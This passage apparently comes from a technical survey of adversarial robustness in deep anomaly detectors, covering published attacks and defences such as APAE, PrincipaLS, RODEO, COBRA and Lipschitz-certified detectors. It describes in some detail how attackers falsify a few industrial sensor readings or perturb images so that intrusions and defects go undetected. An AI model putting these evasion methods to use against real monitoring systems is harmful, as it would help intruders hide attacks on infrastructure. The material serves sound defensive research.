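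The attack objective is the average squared reconstruction error over all n sensors, with changes allowed only in a chosen set K:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat x_i-(x_i+\delta_i)\big)^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\delta_i=0\ \text{ for } i\notin K$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the detector's reconstruction of sensor i's reading from the falsified readings. The attacker also has to compute the changes before the next reading is due, which may leave as little as 10 milliseconds.

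The obvious way to hide an attack is to replay readings recorded on a normal day. Erba and colleagues found that replay hides the attack only if the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. With fewer, it increased the number of alarms, because the sensors depend on one another. For example, in the water tank that Eiteneuer and colleagues describe, combining yesterday's level with today's outflow would break the law that links the two.

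Erba and colleagues therefore designed two attacks that account for these dependencies. In the white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector and its threshold and adjusts the controlled readings one after another to reduce the error. In the black-box attack, the attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning. They eavesdrop on normal operation and train their own autoencoder, which turns anomalous readings into plausible normal ones within milliseconds.

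On WADI, a dataset from a real water distribution system with 82 sensors, falsifying the readings of four sensors lowered the detector's recall, the share of time steps under attack at which it raises an alarm, from 0.68 to 0.12. The detector already missed about a third of those time steps without any falsified readings. At a recall of 0.12, it would still raise about 12 alarms in an attack lasting 100 time steps, so operators who investigate every alarm might still catch a long attack.

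Four readings can matter this much because the error is an average, and a few sensors may account for most of it. If one of the 82 sensors differs from its reconstruction by 3 and the other 81 each differ by 0.1, the average squared error is (9 + 0.81)/82, or about 0.12. If the attacker brings the first sensor to within 0.1 of its reconstruction and the others stay as they are, the average falls to 0.01. In a real detector, the falsified reading also changes the reconstructions of the other sensors, so the attacker has to search instead of correcting sensors one by one. An attacker who can adjust only four readings generally couldn't match a chosen embedding of more than four numbers, but four can be enough to bring the score below the threshold.

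How well an attacker can conceal an attack depends on which sensors they control. Erba and colleagues considered one attacker who can pick the most useful sensors and another who has taken over a single substation and can use only the sensors connected to it. Concealment gets worse as the number of controlled sensors falls. Authenticating the readings would prevent falsification on the way to the centre, but it would burden normal operations, and an attacker who broke into the computer running the detector could still falsify the readings there.

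Image files usually store colours in whole steps, so a budget of 2/255 leaves only five possible settings for each colour value in a pixel, and an attacker has to check that the image still passes the detector after rounding. Someone who ships defective parts to a factory usually can't edit the camera's output, so any disguise has to go on the part itself and work under the factory's lighting and camera angle. Results for direct pixel changes therefore describe an attacker who can edit the image after the camera has taken it.

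### Searching without the detector's gradients

An attacker who can submit inputs and see exact scores does not need the encoder's weights. The simplest method estimates the gradient by slightly changing each input number the attacker controls, one at a time, and recording how the score changes. For the 34 continuous fields of a KDDCUP99 record, each estimate takes 35 queries, so 100 steps take 3,500. For a CIFAR-10 image, 100 steps would take more than 300,000. Other methods use fewer queries, but they have less information than PGD. On CIFAR-10, a query-based attack lowered the hardened COBRA detector's AUROC only from 83.7% to 81.8%, while PGD with full access lowered it to 62.3%.

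Live detectors rarely reveal exact scores. An attacker may learn only whether an input passed, and each failed attempt may alert an operator. Erba and colleagues rule out queries in their black-box setting for this reason. Their attacker doesn't need them, because the autoencoder trained on eavesdropped data learns what normal readings look like rather than a particular detector's decision boundary. The same black-box attack worked against detectors built on three kinds of neural network, and Erba and colleagues also ran their attacks in real time on a physical industrial testbed. Keeping a detector's design and weights secret therefore offers limited protection when the attacker can observe the same normal data that the detector learned from.

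## Defences that retrain the detector or clean its embedding

Secrecy gives limited protection, so designers have also tried to build detectors that keep working when the attacker knows everything about them. One approach is to correct the embedding before computing the score. Another is to train the detector on attacked inputs, so that small alterations change the score less.

### Searching for a better embedding

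Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, set out to stop attackers from lowering an anomaly's reconstruction error. Let M be the set of all copies that an autoencoder can produce. An ideal detector would compare the input with the nearest point of M:

$$\mathrm{err}(x)=\min_{m\in M}\lVert x-m\rVert$$

They prove that changing the input by a distance of at most ε changes this error by at most ε. If an attacker changes x to y, and p is the point of M nearest to y, then

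$$\mathrm{err}(x)\ \le\ \lVert x-p\rVert\ \le\ \lVert x-y\rVert+\lVert y-p\rVert\ \le\ \varepsilon+\mathrm{err}(y)$$

so the error cannot fall by more than ε. Swapping x and y shows that it cannot rise by more than ε either.

An ordinary autoencoder has no such limit, because its encoder may amplify small changes. Suppose normal data has the form (x, 0), the encoder is f(x, y) = x + 10y, and the decoder is g(z) = (z, 0). This autoencoder reconstructs normal data perfectly, but it reconstructs (1, 0.1) as (2, 0), an error of about 1, even though the nearest point it can output, (1, 0), is only 0.1 away.

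APAE, the approximate projection autoencoder of Goodge and colleagues, looks for that nearest copy by adjusting the embedding. It starts from the encoder's output and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the error:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\alpha\,\nabla_z\lVert x-g(z_t)\rVert^2$$

In the example, this moves z from 2 to 1. With a deep decoder, the search can stop at an embedding that is better than its neighbours but not the best, and then the theorem no longer applies. The search also takes time. Lo and colleagues found that adding APAE to an autoencoder reduced the number of images it processed per second by 78%.

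APAE also divides the error in each input field by the median error for that field, so that fields the autoencoder always copies badly do not dominate the score. This can weaken the guarantee because dividing by a median error of 0.01, for example, multiplies any change in that field's error by about 100.

Even an exact search would only limit how much the score changes, and would not give an anomaly a high score. PCA already reconstructs each input as the nearest point it can produce, so the theorem holds for PCA without approximation. But the flood of connections at (500, 0) still has an error of zero.

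### Projecting the embedding onto a few directions

PrincipaLS, the defence of Lo and colleagues, applies PCA inside the autoencoder. A convolutional encoder's embedding is a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. In their tests the grid has 4 by 4 positions. We can write it as a matrix Z with 16 rows, one for each position. PrincipaLS first reduces each row to a single number, its coordinate along one learned direction u. It then reduces the resulting 16 numbers to 8 coordinates c along learned patterns, the columns of a matrix U:

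$$a=(Z-\mu_V)\,u,\qquad c=U^{\top}(a-\mu_S)$$

Here μ_V and μ_S are learned averages. Reversing both steps gives a cleaned embedding of the original size, which the decoder turns into a copy of the image. The averages and directions change only during training, so an attacker's image cannot alter them afterwards.

The projection removes whatever part of the attacker's effect is perpendicular to the learned directions. With two channels and u = (0.6, 0.8), the first step entirely removes a shift of (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u, but leaves a shift of (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. A white-box attacker can aim for shifts along u because PGD can follow gradients through the projection. Lo and colleagues gave the attacker two extra objectives designed to defeat PrincipaLS, but neither lowered the AUROC further.

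This defence creates more invisible directions, along which small changes to the input leave the copy practically unchanged. The digit images in these tests have 1,024 pixels and the copy depends on only 8 numbers, so there are at least 1,016 independent directions of this kind. The score still reflects such changes because it compares the copy with the input. A detector that measured distances using only the 8 coordinates would miss them, so the compression that helps here would make that detector vulnerable.

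Lo and colleagues varied the amount of compression on handwritten digits, using the same attack and a budget of 25/255. All of the results under attack come from detectors trained on attacked images.

| Numbers left in the embedding | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% | 54.9% |
| 4 | 95.1% | 68.1% |
| 8 | 97.3% | 70.6% |
| 12 | 97.3% | 66.7% |
| 16 (first step only) | 96.8% | 56.6% |
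| All (no projection) | 96.4% | 35.7% |

Compression helped until the embedding became too small to describe the normal digit. This is more direct evidence about embedding size and attacks than the MemStream ablation, which had no attacker, and it supports the opposite conclusion. However, it comes from one simple dataset and applies to reconstruction error.

On harder images, PrincipaLS improved detection, but the results were still poor. Against PGD with a budget of 8/255, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.4% without a defence to 24.6%. On industrial parts, with a budget of 2/255, it rose from 3.2% to 24.3%.

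Later tests gave broadly similar results. *Killing It with Zero-Shot* ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 and measured an AUROC of 29.6% for PrincipaLS and 2.0% for APAE. At 8/255 under PGD, *RODEO* reports 23.6% for PrincipaLS, close to the original figure, and 0.0% for APAE. Both defences score below 60% on unaltered photographs from this dataset, so neither works well even without an attacker.

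### Why normal data alone gives too little to train against

Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues made a standard defence for classifiers, attacks the training inputs anew as the network learns and then trains the network on the results. A detector with only normal data can do this by looking for changes that raise the score of a normal input and learning to keep that score low:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}s_\theta(x+\delta)\Big]$$

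where θ stands for the network's weights and the average is over normal inputs x. Nothing in this objective keeps the scores of anomalies high. Deep SVDD's trivial solution, which maps every input to the centre c, still has a loss of zero at any budget.

ARAE, an autoencoder from 2020, trains on normal images altered to move their embeddings as far as possible from those of the originals. Its designers used robustness as a means of learning more meaningful features and so detecting anomalies better. In tests by Lo and colleagues, ARAE's AUROC on digits under PGD was 13.3%, compared with 5.1% for a plain autoencoder. Lo and colleagues attribute the weak protection partly to the attack used in training. Moving the embedding lowered an undefended autoencoder's AUROC on digits only to 77.3%, whereas attacking the reconstruction error directly lowered it to 5.1%.

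Lo and colleagues also measured what happens when the attacker alters only normal images, only anomalies, or both. These are the AUROCs on handwritten digits:

| Detector | Normal images altered | Anomalies altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended autoencoder | 16.7% | 93.9% | 5.1% |
| With adversarial training | 74.5% | 75.3% | 35.7% |
| With adversarial training and PrincipaLS | 90.5% | 88.1% | 70.6% |

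The middle column shows the results for evasion, where the undefended detector did best. Adversarial training greatly reduced the effect of attacks on normal images but made anomalies easier to disguise. On images of clothes, the undefended detector again scored slightly higher than PrincipaLS when the attack changed only anomalies (78.8% against 78.1%). On CIFAR-10, PrincipaLS did better (40.7% against 33.2%).

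Lo and colleagues explain that the defences overfit to altered normal images because their training data contains no anomalies. An autoencoder that learns to copy altered normal images well may also copy altered anomalies more accurately. Lo and colleagues still recommend adversarial training because their main test alters both normal and anomalous images. Their results on digits are evidence against adversarial training for an operator who worries about intruders rather than induced false alarms.

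### The same limitation in time series

Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, train a detector for multivariate time series, such as readings from many sensors, together with a second network that tries to disturb it. The second network outputs a mask M with a number between 0 and 1 for every moment. The mask blends the recording X with a baseline B, the average reading of each sensor:

$$\tilde X=X\odot M+(1-M)\odot B$$

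where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The second network tries to raise the anomaly score of normal recordings while keeping the sum of the mask's entries small. The detector learns to give both the original and the disturbed recording a low score.

Hojjati and Armanfard intend the penalty on the mask to confine the disturbance to a few moments. As printed, however, their formula replaces a reading where the mask is 0 and keeps it where the mask is 1, so a mask whose entries have a small sum changes most of the recording. They also prove that noise of size ε in the masked recording shifts the score by at most ε times the sum of the mask's entries times a constant of the detector. The finished detector doesn't use a mask, so it doesn't get the tighter limit that a sparse mask would give.

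The training improved detection. On SVDB, a set of heart recordings, the full method scored 0.48 on VUS-PR, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that allows for small timing errors. The same detector without the second network scored 0.11. When Hojjati and Armanfard replaced up to 20% of the values in the test recordings with extreme ones, or added noise that drifted over time, ARTA lost accuracy more slowly than the methods they compared it with.

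Those tests show that the detector tolerates faulty sensors. An intruder would instead search for changes that lower an anomaly's score, and ARTA neither trains on such changes nor tests against them. Because ARTA learns only from disturbed normal recordings, the results on digits are a reason to check whether it makes evasion easier.

### Generating anomalies that resemble normal data

Adversarial training can use artificial anomalies as examples for the detector to separate from normal data. *RODEO* argues that these should lie close to the normal data, and illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose that normal inputs have a mean of 0 and real anomalies a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier trained on normal data and artificial anomalies centred on 4 puts its boundary at 2. If an attacker can shift each real anomaly by 0.5 towards 0, the classifier misses about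 7% of them. If the artificial anomalies are centred on 8 instead, the boundary moves to 4 and the classifier misses about 69% with the same shift.

Artificial anomalies also need variety. In the same model with more dimensions, if they all lie around a single point, the classifier learns to use only the direction from the normal data to that point. It ignores every perpendicular direction, and a real anomaly on the opposite side passes as normal. If the artificial anomalies surround the normal data, the best boundary is a sphere, which catches anomalies in any direction that are as far out as the artificial ones.

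RODEO generates its artificial anomalies from normal images and words. For photographs of screws, it finds related words such as "nail" and adds descriptions of defects such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a normal photograph, and a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, turns the noisy photograph into an image that matches one of those descriptions. CLIP, the network trained on images with text, guides the process, and a filter discards results that still look normal. A classifier then learns to separate normal images from artificial anomalies while an attacker alters both.

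*RODEO* reports an average AUROC of 83.7% on unaltered images from 11 datasets and 63.5% under PGD, with perturbations limited to 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. AutoAttack gave almost the same average, 63.8%. Results under PGD range from 94.6% on handwritten digits to 33.8% on house numbers and 14.9% on industrial parts.

The benefit of the generated images depended on the data. On CIFAR-10, the same training with ordinary ImageNet photographs as anomalies gave 69.3% under attack, compared with 70.2% for RODEO. On CT scans of heads, it gave 1.3%, compared with 68.6% for RODEO. ImageNet photographs resemble CIFAR-10 images but not CT scans, which fits the argument that training anomalies should be close to the normal data. Using random noise as anomalies did worst, averaging 7.1% over six datasets.

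### Distorting normal images and contrasting the results

COBRA, by Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, makes artificial anomalies by distorting normal images in at least two ways, for example by shuffling four tiles, pasting a patch in the wrong place or blurring heavily. It needs neither words nor a pretrained generator. Some distortions, such as rotating a round object, don't make an image abnormal. COBRA therefore trains a separate network to recognise distortions, estimates the density of its embeddings for normal images, and keeps distorting an image until its embedding has a lower density than those of about 95% of normal images.

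The detector then learns by contrast. Ordinary contrastive learning pulls together two lightly altered versions of an image and pushes all other images away. In a detector this also pushes normal images away from each other, which works against a clear boundary between normal data and anomalies. COBRA adds a specific push between each image and its own distorted version. With x⁺ for the lightly altered version, x⁻ for the distorted one and sim for the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the loss for one pair is

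$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,x^+)/t}-e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,x^-)/t}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,x_k)/t}}$$

The constant t sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity, and the sum covers x⁺ and the images that ordinary contrastive learning pushes away. Attacked images are treated as further versions of the original that must stay close to it. The printed formula fails if x is more similar to x⁻ than to x⁺, because it then takes the logarithm of a negative number, so the working code presumably handles this case differently.

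Over ten datasets, COBRA averaged 84.1% on unaltered images and 65.8% under PGD attacks, with perturbation budgets of 4/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. On industrial parts, it scored 89.1% on unaltered images and 75.1% under attack. Replacing the new loss with the ordinary contrastive loss and removing an added classifier lowered the average under attack on four of the datasets from 71.0% to 60.8%.

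The choice of distortion mattered more for some data than for others. On industrial parts, training without artificial anomalies gave 10.8% under attack, rotated images gave 12.9%, and images with a pasted patch gave 70.8%. A pasted patch looks a lot like a manufacturing defect, so most of COBRA's success there may come from that resemblance. On ImageNet photographs, where the anomalies are different objects, rotation gave 58.2%, patches gave 43.4%, and COBRA's mix of distortions gave 57.0%.

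COBRA's AUROC is sometimes higher under attack than on unaltered images. It rises from 60.7% to 84.9% on carpets and from 92.8% to 96.4% on handwritten digits. An attacker could leave the images unaltered, so the true figure for carpets under attack is at most 60.7%. Correcting that entry alone lowers the average for industrial parts only from 75.1% to 73.5%. But if the attack's search failed on carpets, it may also have missed evading inputs elsewhere. One possible cause is that COBRA scores an image by its most similar training image, which can change abruptly during the search.

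*PatchGuard* also trains on artificial anomalies. It uses a vision transformer and marks where in the image the anomaly lies.

### Reusing features from a robust classifier

ZARND, the nearest-neighbour method in *Killing It with Zero-Shot*, does not train on the detector's own data. Its embeddings come from a ResNet-18 that others adversarially trained to classify ImageNet photographs. That network needed no artificial anomalies because ImageNet's labels already gave it many kinds of objects to tell apart.

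ZARND's robustness carries over only partly to other images. On CIFAR-100, it scored 62.9% under PGD and 60.1% under AutoAttack in the original test, but a longer PGD search by Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues lowered the score to 47.6% with the same budget. On images of house numbers, it scored 53.5% without an attack and 9.6% under attack.

The table compares the defences on two datasets, with the AUROC on unaltered images first and under PGD second. The PGD budget is 2/255 for industrial parts. For CIFAR-10, it is 8/255 for RODEO and 4/255 for the others. RODEO's figures and APAE's result on industrial parts come from the *RODEO* paper, and the rest come from Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues.

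| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Industrial parts |
|---|---|---|
| APAE | 56.3% / 2.2% | 62.1% / 3.9% |
| PrincipaLS | 58.3% / 33.2% | 63.6% / 24.4% |
| ZARND | 89.7% / 56.0% | 71.6% / 30.1% |
| COBRA | 83.7% / 62.3% | 89.1% / 75.1% |
| RODEO | 87.4% / 70.2% | 61.5% / 14.9% |

RODEO has the highest score under attack on CIFAR-10, despite facing twice the attack budget, but does worse than ZARND and PrincipaLS on industrial parts. Overlapping groups designed the last three methods in the table and ran all of these tests. The tests altered normal images as well as anomalies, so their scores do not measure how much harder evasion became. Training on attacked anomalies, as RODEO and COBRA do, is more likely to hinder evasion than the normal-only training that made digits easier to disguise.

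### The price on ordinary data

Adversarial training usually makes detectors less accurate on unaltered images. COBRA's average AUROC on such images was 84.1% with adversarial training and 90.7% without it. The loss can be much greater for particular products. On photographs of pills, COBRA scored 57.7%, hardly better than guessing, while the undefended PatchCore scored 96.6%. Under attack, PatchCore fell to 2.0% and COBRA to 53.2%. A factory inspecting pills would have to consider an attack quite likely before replacing PatchCore with COBRA.

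PrincipaLS is an exception on simple images, where it improved the AUROC on unaltered digits from 96.4% to 97.3% and slowed the detector by only 13%. Classifiers tolerate less compression. When Lo and colleagues inserted the same projection into an image classifier, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell to 36.0%, compared with 83.3% for adversarial training without the projection.

Training a detector against one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. Lo and colleagues tested detectors on images they had altered to fool a different detector, as a black-box attacker might. On digits, adversarial training alone lowered the AUROC from 79.0% to 69.1%, while adversarial training with PrincipaLS raised it to 86.6%.

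### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training prepares a detector for the kind of change used in training, which in these methods is a small change to every pixel. Lo and colleagues also tested much larger changes to only the outermost ring of pixels. On digits, each border pixel could change by up to 160/255, compared with 25/255 when every pixel could change. The detector with adversarial training alone scored 15.5% under the border attack, down from 35.7% under the attack used in training, while PrincipaLS scored 63.6%. On surveillance video, where border pixels could change by up to 80/255, adversarial training alone scored 0.0% and PrincipaLS 5.1%.

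A large change along an invisible direction is also outside the budget, and adversarial training cannot remove all such directions. COBRA scores a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers using a 128-number embedding, so at least 2,944 independent directions remain invisible in every linear region. Training the embedding to stay steady under small changes does not stop it from staying steady under large ones. Artificial anomalies can prevent this if they contain the right large changes.

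In the login example, the encoder f(x, y) = x ignores the number of failed logins, y. Adversarial training on normal data would leave this unchanged, because changes in y never raise the score. Artificial anomalies with many connections would not help either, since x alone separates them from normal data. Artificial anomalies with many failed logins would force the encoder to use y. It could still output a single number, such as |x − 1| + |y|, which is zero only for the normal record (1, 0). The minimum number of invisible directions would not change, but the password guesser at (1, 50) would now have an embedding of 50 and set off the alarm.

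## Defences based on randomness and on proven limits

Retraining cannot remove every invisible direction from a detector that scores a compressed embedding. A designer can make those directions hard to find by choosing them at random and keeping the choice secret. Another defence, which needs no secrecy, is to prove a limit on how much a change of a given size can lower the anomaly score.

### A secret random projection

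Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines* (2018), added a random projection to a one-class support vector machine, an older type of detector. It draws a flat boundary between the normal records and the origin, as far from the origin as possible, and flags whatever falls on the origin's side. The distance from the origin to the boundary, called the margin, is ρ/‖w‖, where the weight vector w sets the boundary's direction and ρ its offset.

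Before training, they turn each record x of d numbers into r numbers:

$$z(x)=\cos(xA+b)$$

The matrix A has d rows and r columns of random Gaussian numbers, b is a list of r random angles, and the cosine applies to each number separately. They assume that the attacker never learns the projection and so has to plan every change in the original space. They propose choosing a projection that keeps the training data compact, because some random projections make normal data and anomalies overlap. An attacker with similar data could apply the same criterion, which might make the projection easier to guess.

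The attack they study is poisoning. The attacker slips distorted anomalies into the training data, which pulls the boundary towards the origin so that later anomalies pass. If w is the weight vector after clean training and w′ the one after poisoned training, their theorem for small distortions is

$$\lVert w\rVert\ \le\ \lVert w'\rVert+\frac{3\sqrt r}{2}$$

*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues), a set of slides on the same work, concludes that projecting to fewer dimensions limits what a poisoner can do, because a smaller r tightens the bound. The theorem does not support this, because the bound holds whatever the attacker does. Training makes w a weighted average of the transformed records, each of which consists of r cosines, so neither the records nor w can be longer than √r.

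The only experiment compares the two sides of the inequality on handwritten digits, with 5% of the training records distorted. For r = 210, w had a length of 1,969 and the bound was 2,095. For r = 393, the length was 2,734 and the bound was 2,908. The theorem's constraints cap the length at about 14.5 for r = 210, so the calculation must have used a different scale. Weerasinghe and colleagues report no detection rates.

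The case for keeping a random projection secret is stronger when the attack is evasion. A random linear projection W shrinks nearly all distances by about the same factor, so an attacker who doesn't know W typically has to halve the distance between an anomaly and a normal input to halve the distance between their embeddings. An attacker who knows W only has to remove the part of the difference that W preserves.

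### What several projections leave invisible

Even an attacker who knows the projections has less room if the detector uses several. A change is invisible to all of them only if it lies in every null space at once. Stacking k independent random projections of D rows each gives a matrix with kD rows, which with probability 1 are as independent as they can be. The number of directions that stay invisible is therefore

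$$\max(d-kD,\ 0)$$

In the login example, a projection that outputs x misses the 50 failed logins in (1, 50), but a second projection that outputs x + y gives 51 instead of the normal 1. For KDDCUP99 records, with d = 121 and D = 8, one projection leaves 113 invisible directions, 15 projections leave one, and 16 leave none. The cosine features behave similarly for small changes. With 784 pixels, one projection to 393 numbers leaves 391 invisible directions, and two leave none. However, distant inputs can still produce the same features because the cosine repeats.

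The benefit depends on how the system combines the detectors' results. If each of 16 projections has its own detector and the system raises an alarm only when more than half of them do, the attacker has to fool only eight. That means satisfying 8 × 8 = 64 equations, which leaves 57 free directions. If the system instead raises an alarm whenever any detector does, the attacker must fool all 16, but there are more false alarms. When each detector wrongly flags 1% of normal records, the whole system may wrongly flag up to 16%.

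Near-collisions can remain even when there are enough projections to rule out exact collisions. If every row of the stacked matrix has length 1 and kD is larger than d, the smallest factor by which the matrix scales a change to the record is roughly √(kD/d) − 1, according to a standard estimate for random matrices. With 16 projections of the KDDCUP99 records, this is about 0.03, compared with about 1 for a typical change, so an attacker who knows the matrix can still change a record substantially while barely changing its embeddings. Raising the smallest factor to half the typical one takes about 61 projections, and the embeddings then contain 488 numbers in total, four times as many as the record.

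### What an attacker can learn about the projections

Normal data reveals nothing about a matrix drawn independently of it, so the eavesdropping attack of Erba and colleagues would not uncover a secret projection. Exact scores would. By the chain rule, the gradient of any score computed from Wx is a combination of the rows of W. An attacker who estimates the gradient at D different inputs will usually get D independent combinations, which are enough to work out the null space. Each estimate takes d + 1 queries, so the total is about

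$$D(d+1)$$

or 976 for d = 121 and D = 8. The cosine features leak in the same way because they depend on x only through xA, but 784 pixels and r = 210 would require about 165,000 queries. If the detector reveals only whether it raised an alarm, the attacker first has to find inputs right at the threshold, which takes more queries and sets off alarms. The defender can also redraw the projection regularly, at the price of storing the original normal records and computing their embeddings again each time.

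An attacker without query access can draw many projections of their own and look for a change that works on most of them. This achieves little against the linear projection. The squared embedding distance averages D/d times the squared input distance, so the best change on average is to make the anomaly more normal. The approach works much better when the random versions of a detector share a weakness.

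### Detectors that failed once the attacker knew about them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors designed to recognise images altered to fool a classifier. They defeated all ten, usually by adding the detector to the quantity that the attack minimises. Their attacker has to fool the classifier and evade the detector. An attacker facing only an anomaly detector has no classifier to fool, but has to evade the detector with an input that is still harmful.

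One of the ten, by Feinman and colleagues, closely resembles an anomaly detector. It estimates the density of normal embeddings and flags inputs where the density is low. To beat it on handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner minimised

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+c\,\big(\ell(x')+\max(-\log \hat p(x')-m,\ 0)\big)$$

where ℓ is small when the classifier makes the desired mistake, $\hat p$ is the estimated density, and m is the median of −log $\hat p$ on the training data. The last term disappears once the altered image looks more typical than half of the training images. The average change needed rose from 2.05 to 3.81, measured as total length, and people could begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 the attack needed no such term, because 80% of the altered images already had a higher estimated density than the originals. Keeping the training data secret did not help either. An attacker who estimated the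 density from a separate 5% of the data did equally well on the digits.

Three of the seven papers behind these detectors relied on PCA. Hendrycks and Gimpel flagged images with unusually large components along the directions in which normal images vary least. This worked on digits because their border pixels are almost always black, and attacks not designed to avoid detection brighten them slightly. An attack confined to the leading directions went undetected, for the same reason that PCA perfectly reconstructs anomalies within the subspace it keeps.

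Bhagoji and colleagues instead gave the classifier only the leading directions. Carlini and Wagner built 26 versions and found that keeping 25 of 784 directions nearly tripled the change needed to fool a fully connected network. A convolutional network without the defence was still harder to fool, and adding the defence to one made no difference, so the network design mattered more than the number of dimensions.

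The detector that held up best ran the classifier 30 times, switching off different neurons at random each time (a technique called dropout), and flagged images on which the outputs disagreed. When the attacker did not know about the detector, it caught 75% of the altered digits and 95% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. It still caught 60% of altered images in a first attack aimed at it. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random selections of neurons and searched for one change that fooled the network under all of them. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the change had to be about five times larger than without the defence, but people still could not see it.

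### What a test against an informed attacker requires

Carlini and Wagner distinguish attackers who don't know the detector exists, attackers who know everything about it, and attackers who know its design and training method but not its weights. To test a detector against the third kind, researchers train a copy on separate data and check whether inputs that fool the copy also fool the original.

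To test a detector against a fully informed attacker, the tester has to write an objective that is low only when the attack succeeds and that changes smoothly enough for a search to follow. Running a standard attack on the finished detector is not enough. The dropout detector looked robust until the objective was changed, because the first objective varied over several orders of magnitude and no fixed weight c could balance it against the size of the change to the input. The search should also average over any random choices the detector makes, and it may need a smoother substitute for a nearest-neighbour step, such as the distance-predicting network of Khan and Krawczyk.

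Carlini and Wagner also recommend testing defences against strong iterative attacks and on more than one dataset, publishing the code, and reporting the share of attacks caught when only 1% of unaltered inputs set off an alarm.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019) compressed a classifier's internal representations with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and estimated the density of normal images in the result. The protected classifier stayed above 80% accuracy on digits and 70% on CIFAR-10 under three attacks, including PGD. But the attacks targeted only the classifier. They left attacks on the detector to future work, so the results don't show whether the defence would withstand them. They also had to include attacked images when fitting t-SNE, because a map learned from normal images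 alone did not separate normal from attacked images, so a designer with only normal data could not expect this version to help.

### How a limit on the score protects an anomaly

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose that the score s is Lipschitz with constant K, meaning that moving the input by any distance changes the score by at most K times that distance. If an anomaly a scores above the threshold T, then

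$$s(a+\delta)\ \ge\ s(a)-K\lVert\delta\rVert\ >\ T\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert<\frac{s(a)-T}{K}$$

No search can find a change smaller than this that hides a. When the score is the plain distance from an embedding to a centre or to the nearest stored embedding, K can be the encoder's upper constant L₂. A squared distance, as in Deep SVDD, has no single K for all inputs, but taking the square root fixes this without changing which inputs score higher.

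The encoder f(x, y) = (x + 100y, 0.01x, y) from the discussion of search attacks has K ≈ 100. With a threshold of 0.1, the anomaly (5, 0) scores about 5, so the guarantee covers changes up to (5 − 0.1)/100 = 0.049. The successful attack lowered y by 0.05, just outside that limit. If K were 1, the guarantee would cover changes up to 4.9 for the same score.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that networks with a built-in limit provide this guarantee from one ordinary run, without a separate verification program. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for classifiers, with the gap between class outputs in place of s(a) − T. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the classifier guarantee to detect manipulated inputs, a different problem from anomaly detection and the one Carlini and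 Wagner studied. For time series, Hojjati and Armanfard use spectral normalization to make ARTA's score Lipschitz, but state that their theorem gives no global guarantee of robustness.

Random noise can also provide a proven limit, and the noise does not have to be secret. Take any score between 0 and 1, and let S(x) be its average when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) proves, to certify the features of an encoder, that Φ⁻¹(S(x)) changes by at most 1/σ times the distance x moves, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. If the detection threshold is 0.5, an anomaly with an average score of 0.9 would therefore stay detected for changes up to 1.28σ. This works for any encoder, but a detector has to estimate the average from many noisy copies, so in practice the guarantee holds only with high probability.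 More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but also blurs small defects.

### A detector that learns the distance to normal data

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) presents OCSDF, a detector with K = 1. The network is trained to estimate the signed distance from an input to the edge of the region that normal data occupies, positive inside and negative outside. The anomaly score is the negative of this estimate. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then sorts the resulting numbers within small groups. Neither step can increase the distance between two inputs.

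A constant function also satisfies the required limit, so the network needs artificial anomalies to learn anything. Training starts with random inputs, moves them along the gradient towards the current boundary, and teaches the network to separate them from normal data by as wide a margin as the limit allows. Béthune and colleagues prove that the best possible network equals the true signed distance, up to a constant, if the artificial anomalies fill all the space outside the normal region except a narrow gap. The faster procedure they use in practice gives up some of these guarantees.

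Since no score can move by more than the size of the change, a lower limit on AUROC under attack can be calculated without running an attack. The table shows these certified limits, averaged over ten choices of the normal class. The size of a change is its total length over all pixels, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Largest change | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 57.4% |
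| 8/255 | 93.2% | 53.1% |
| 16/255 | 89.9% | 48.8% |
| 36/255 | 78.4% | 38.4% |
| 72/255 | 57.5% | 22.5% |

The averages combine very different results for individual digits. At 72/255, the certified AUROC was 96.2% when 0s were normal and 14.1% when 2s were. The calculation assumes the attacker can alter both normal inputs and anomalies, which moves their scores closer by twice the size of the change. If the attacker alters only the anomalies, the gap between the scores closes half as fast, so the guarantee at 72/255 is the value in the 36/255 row, which is 78.4% for digits.

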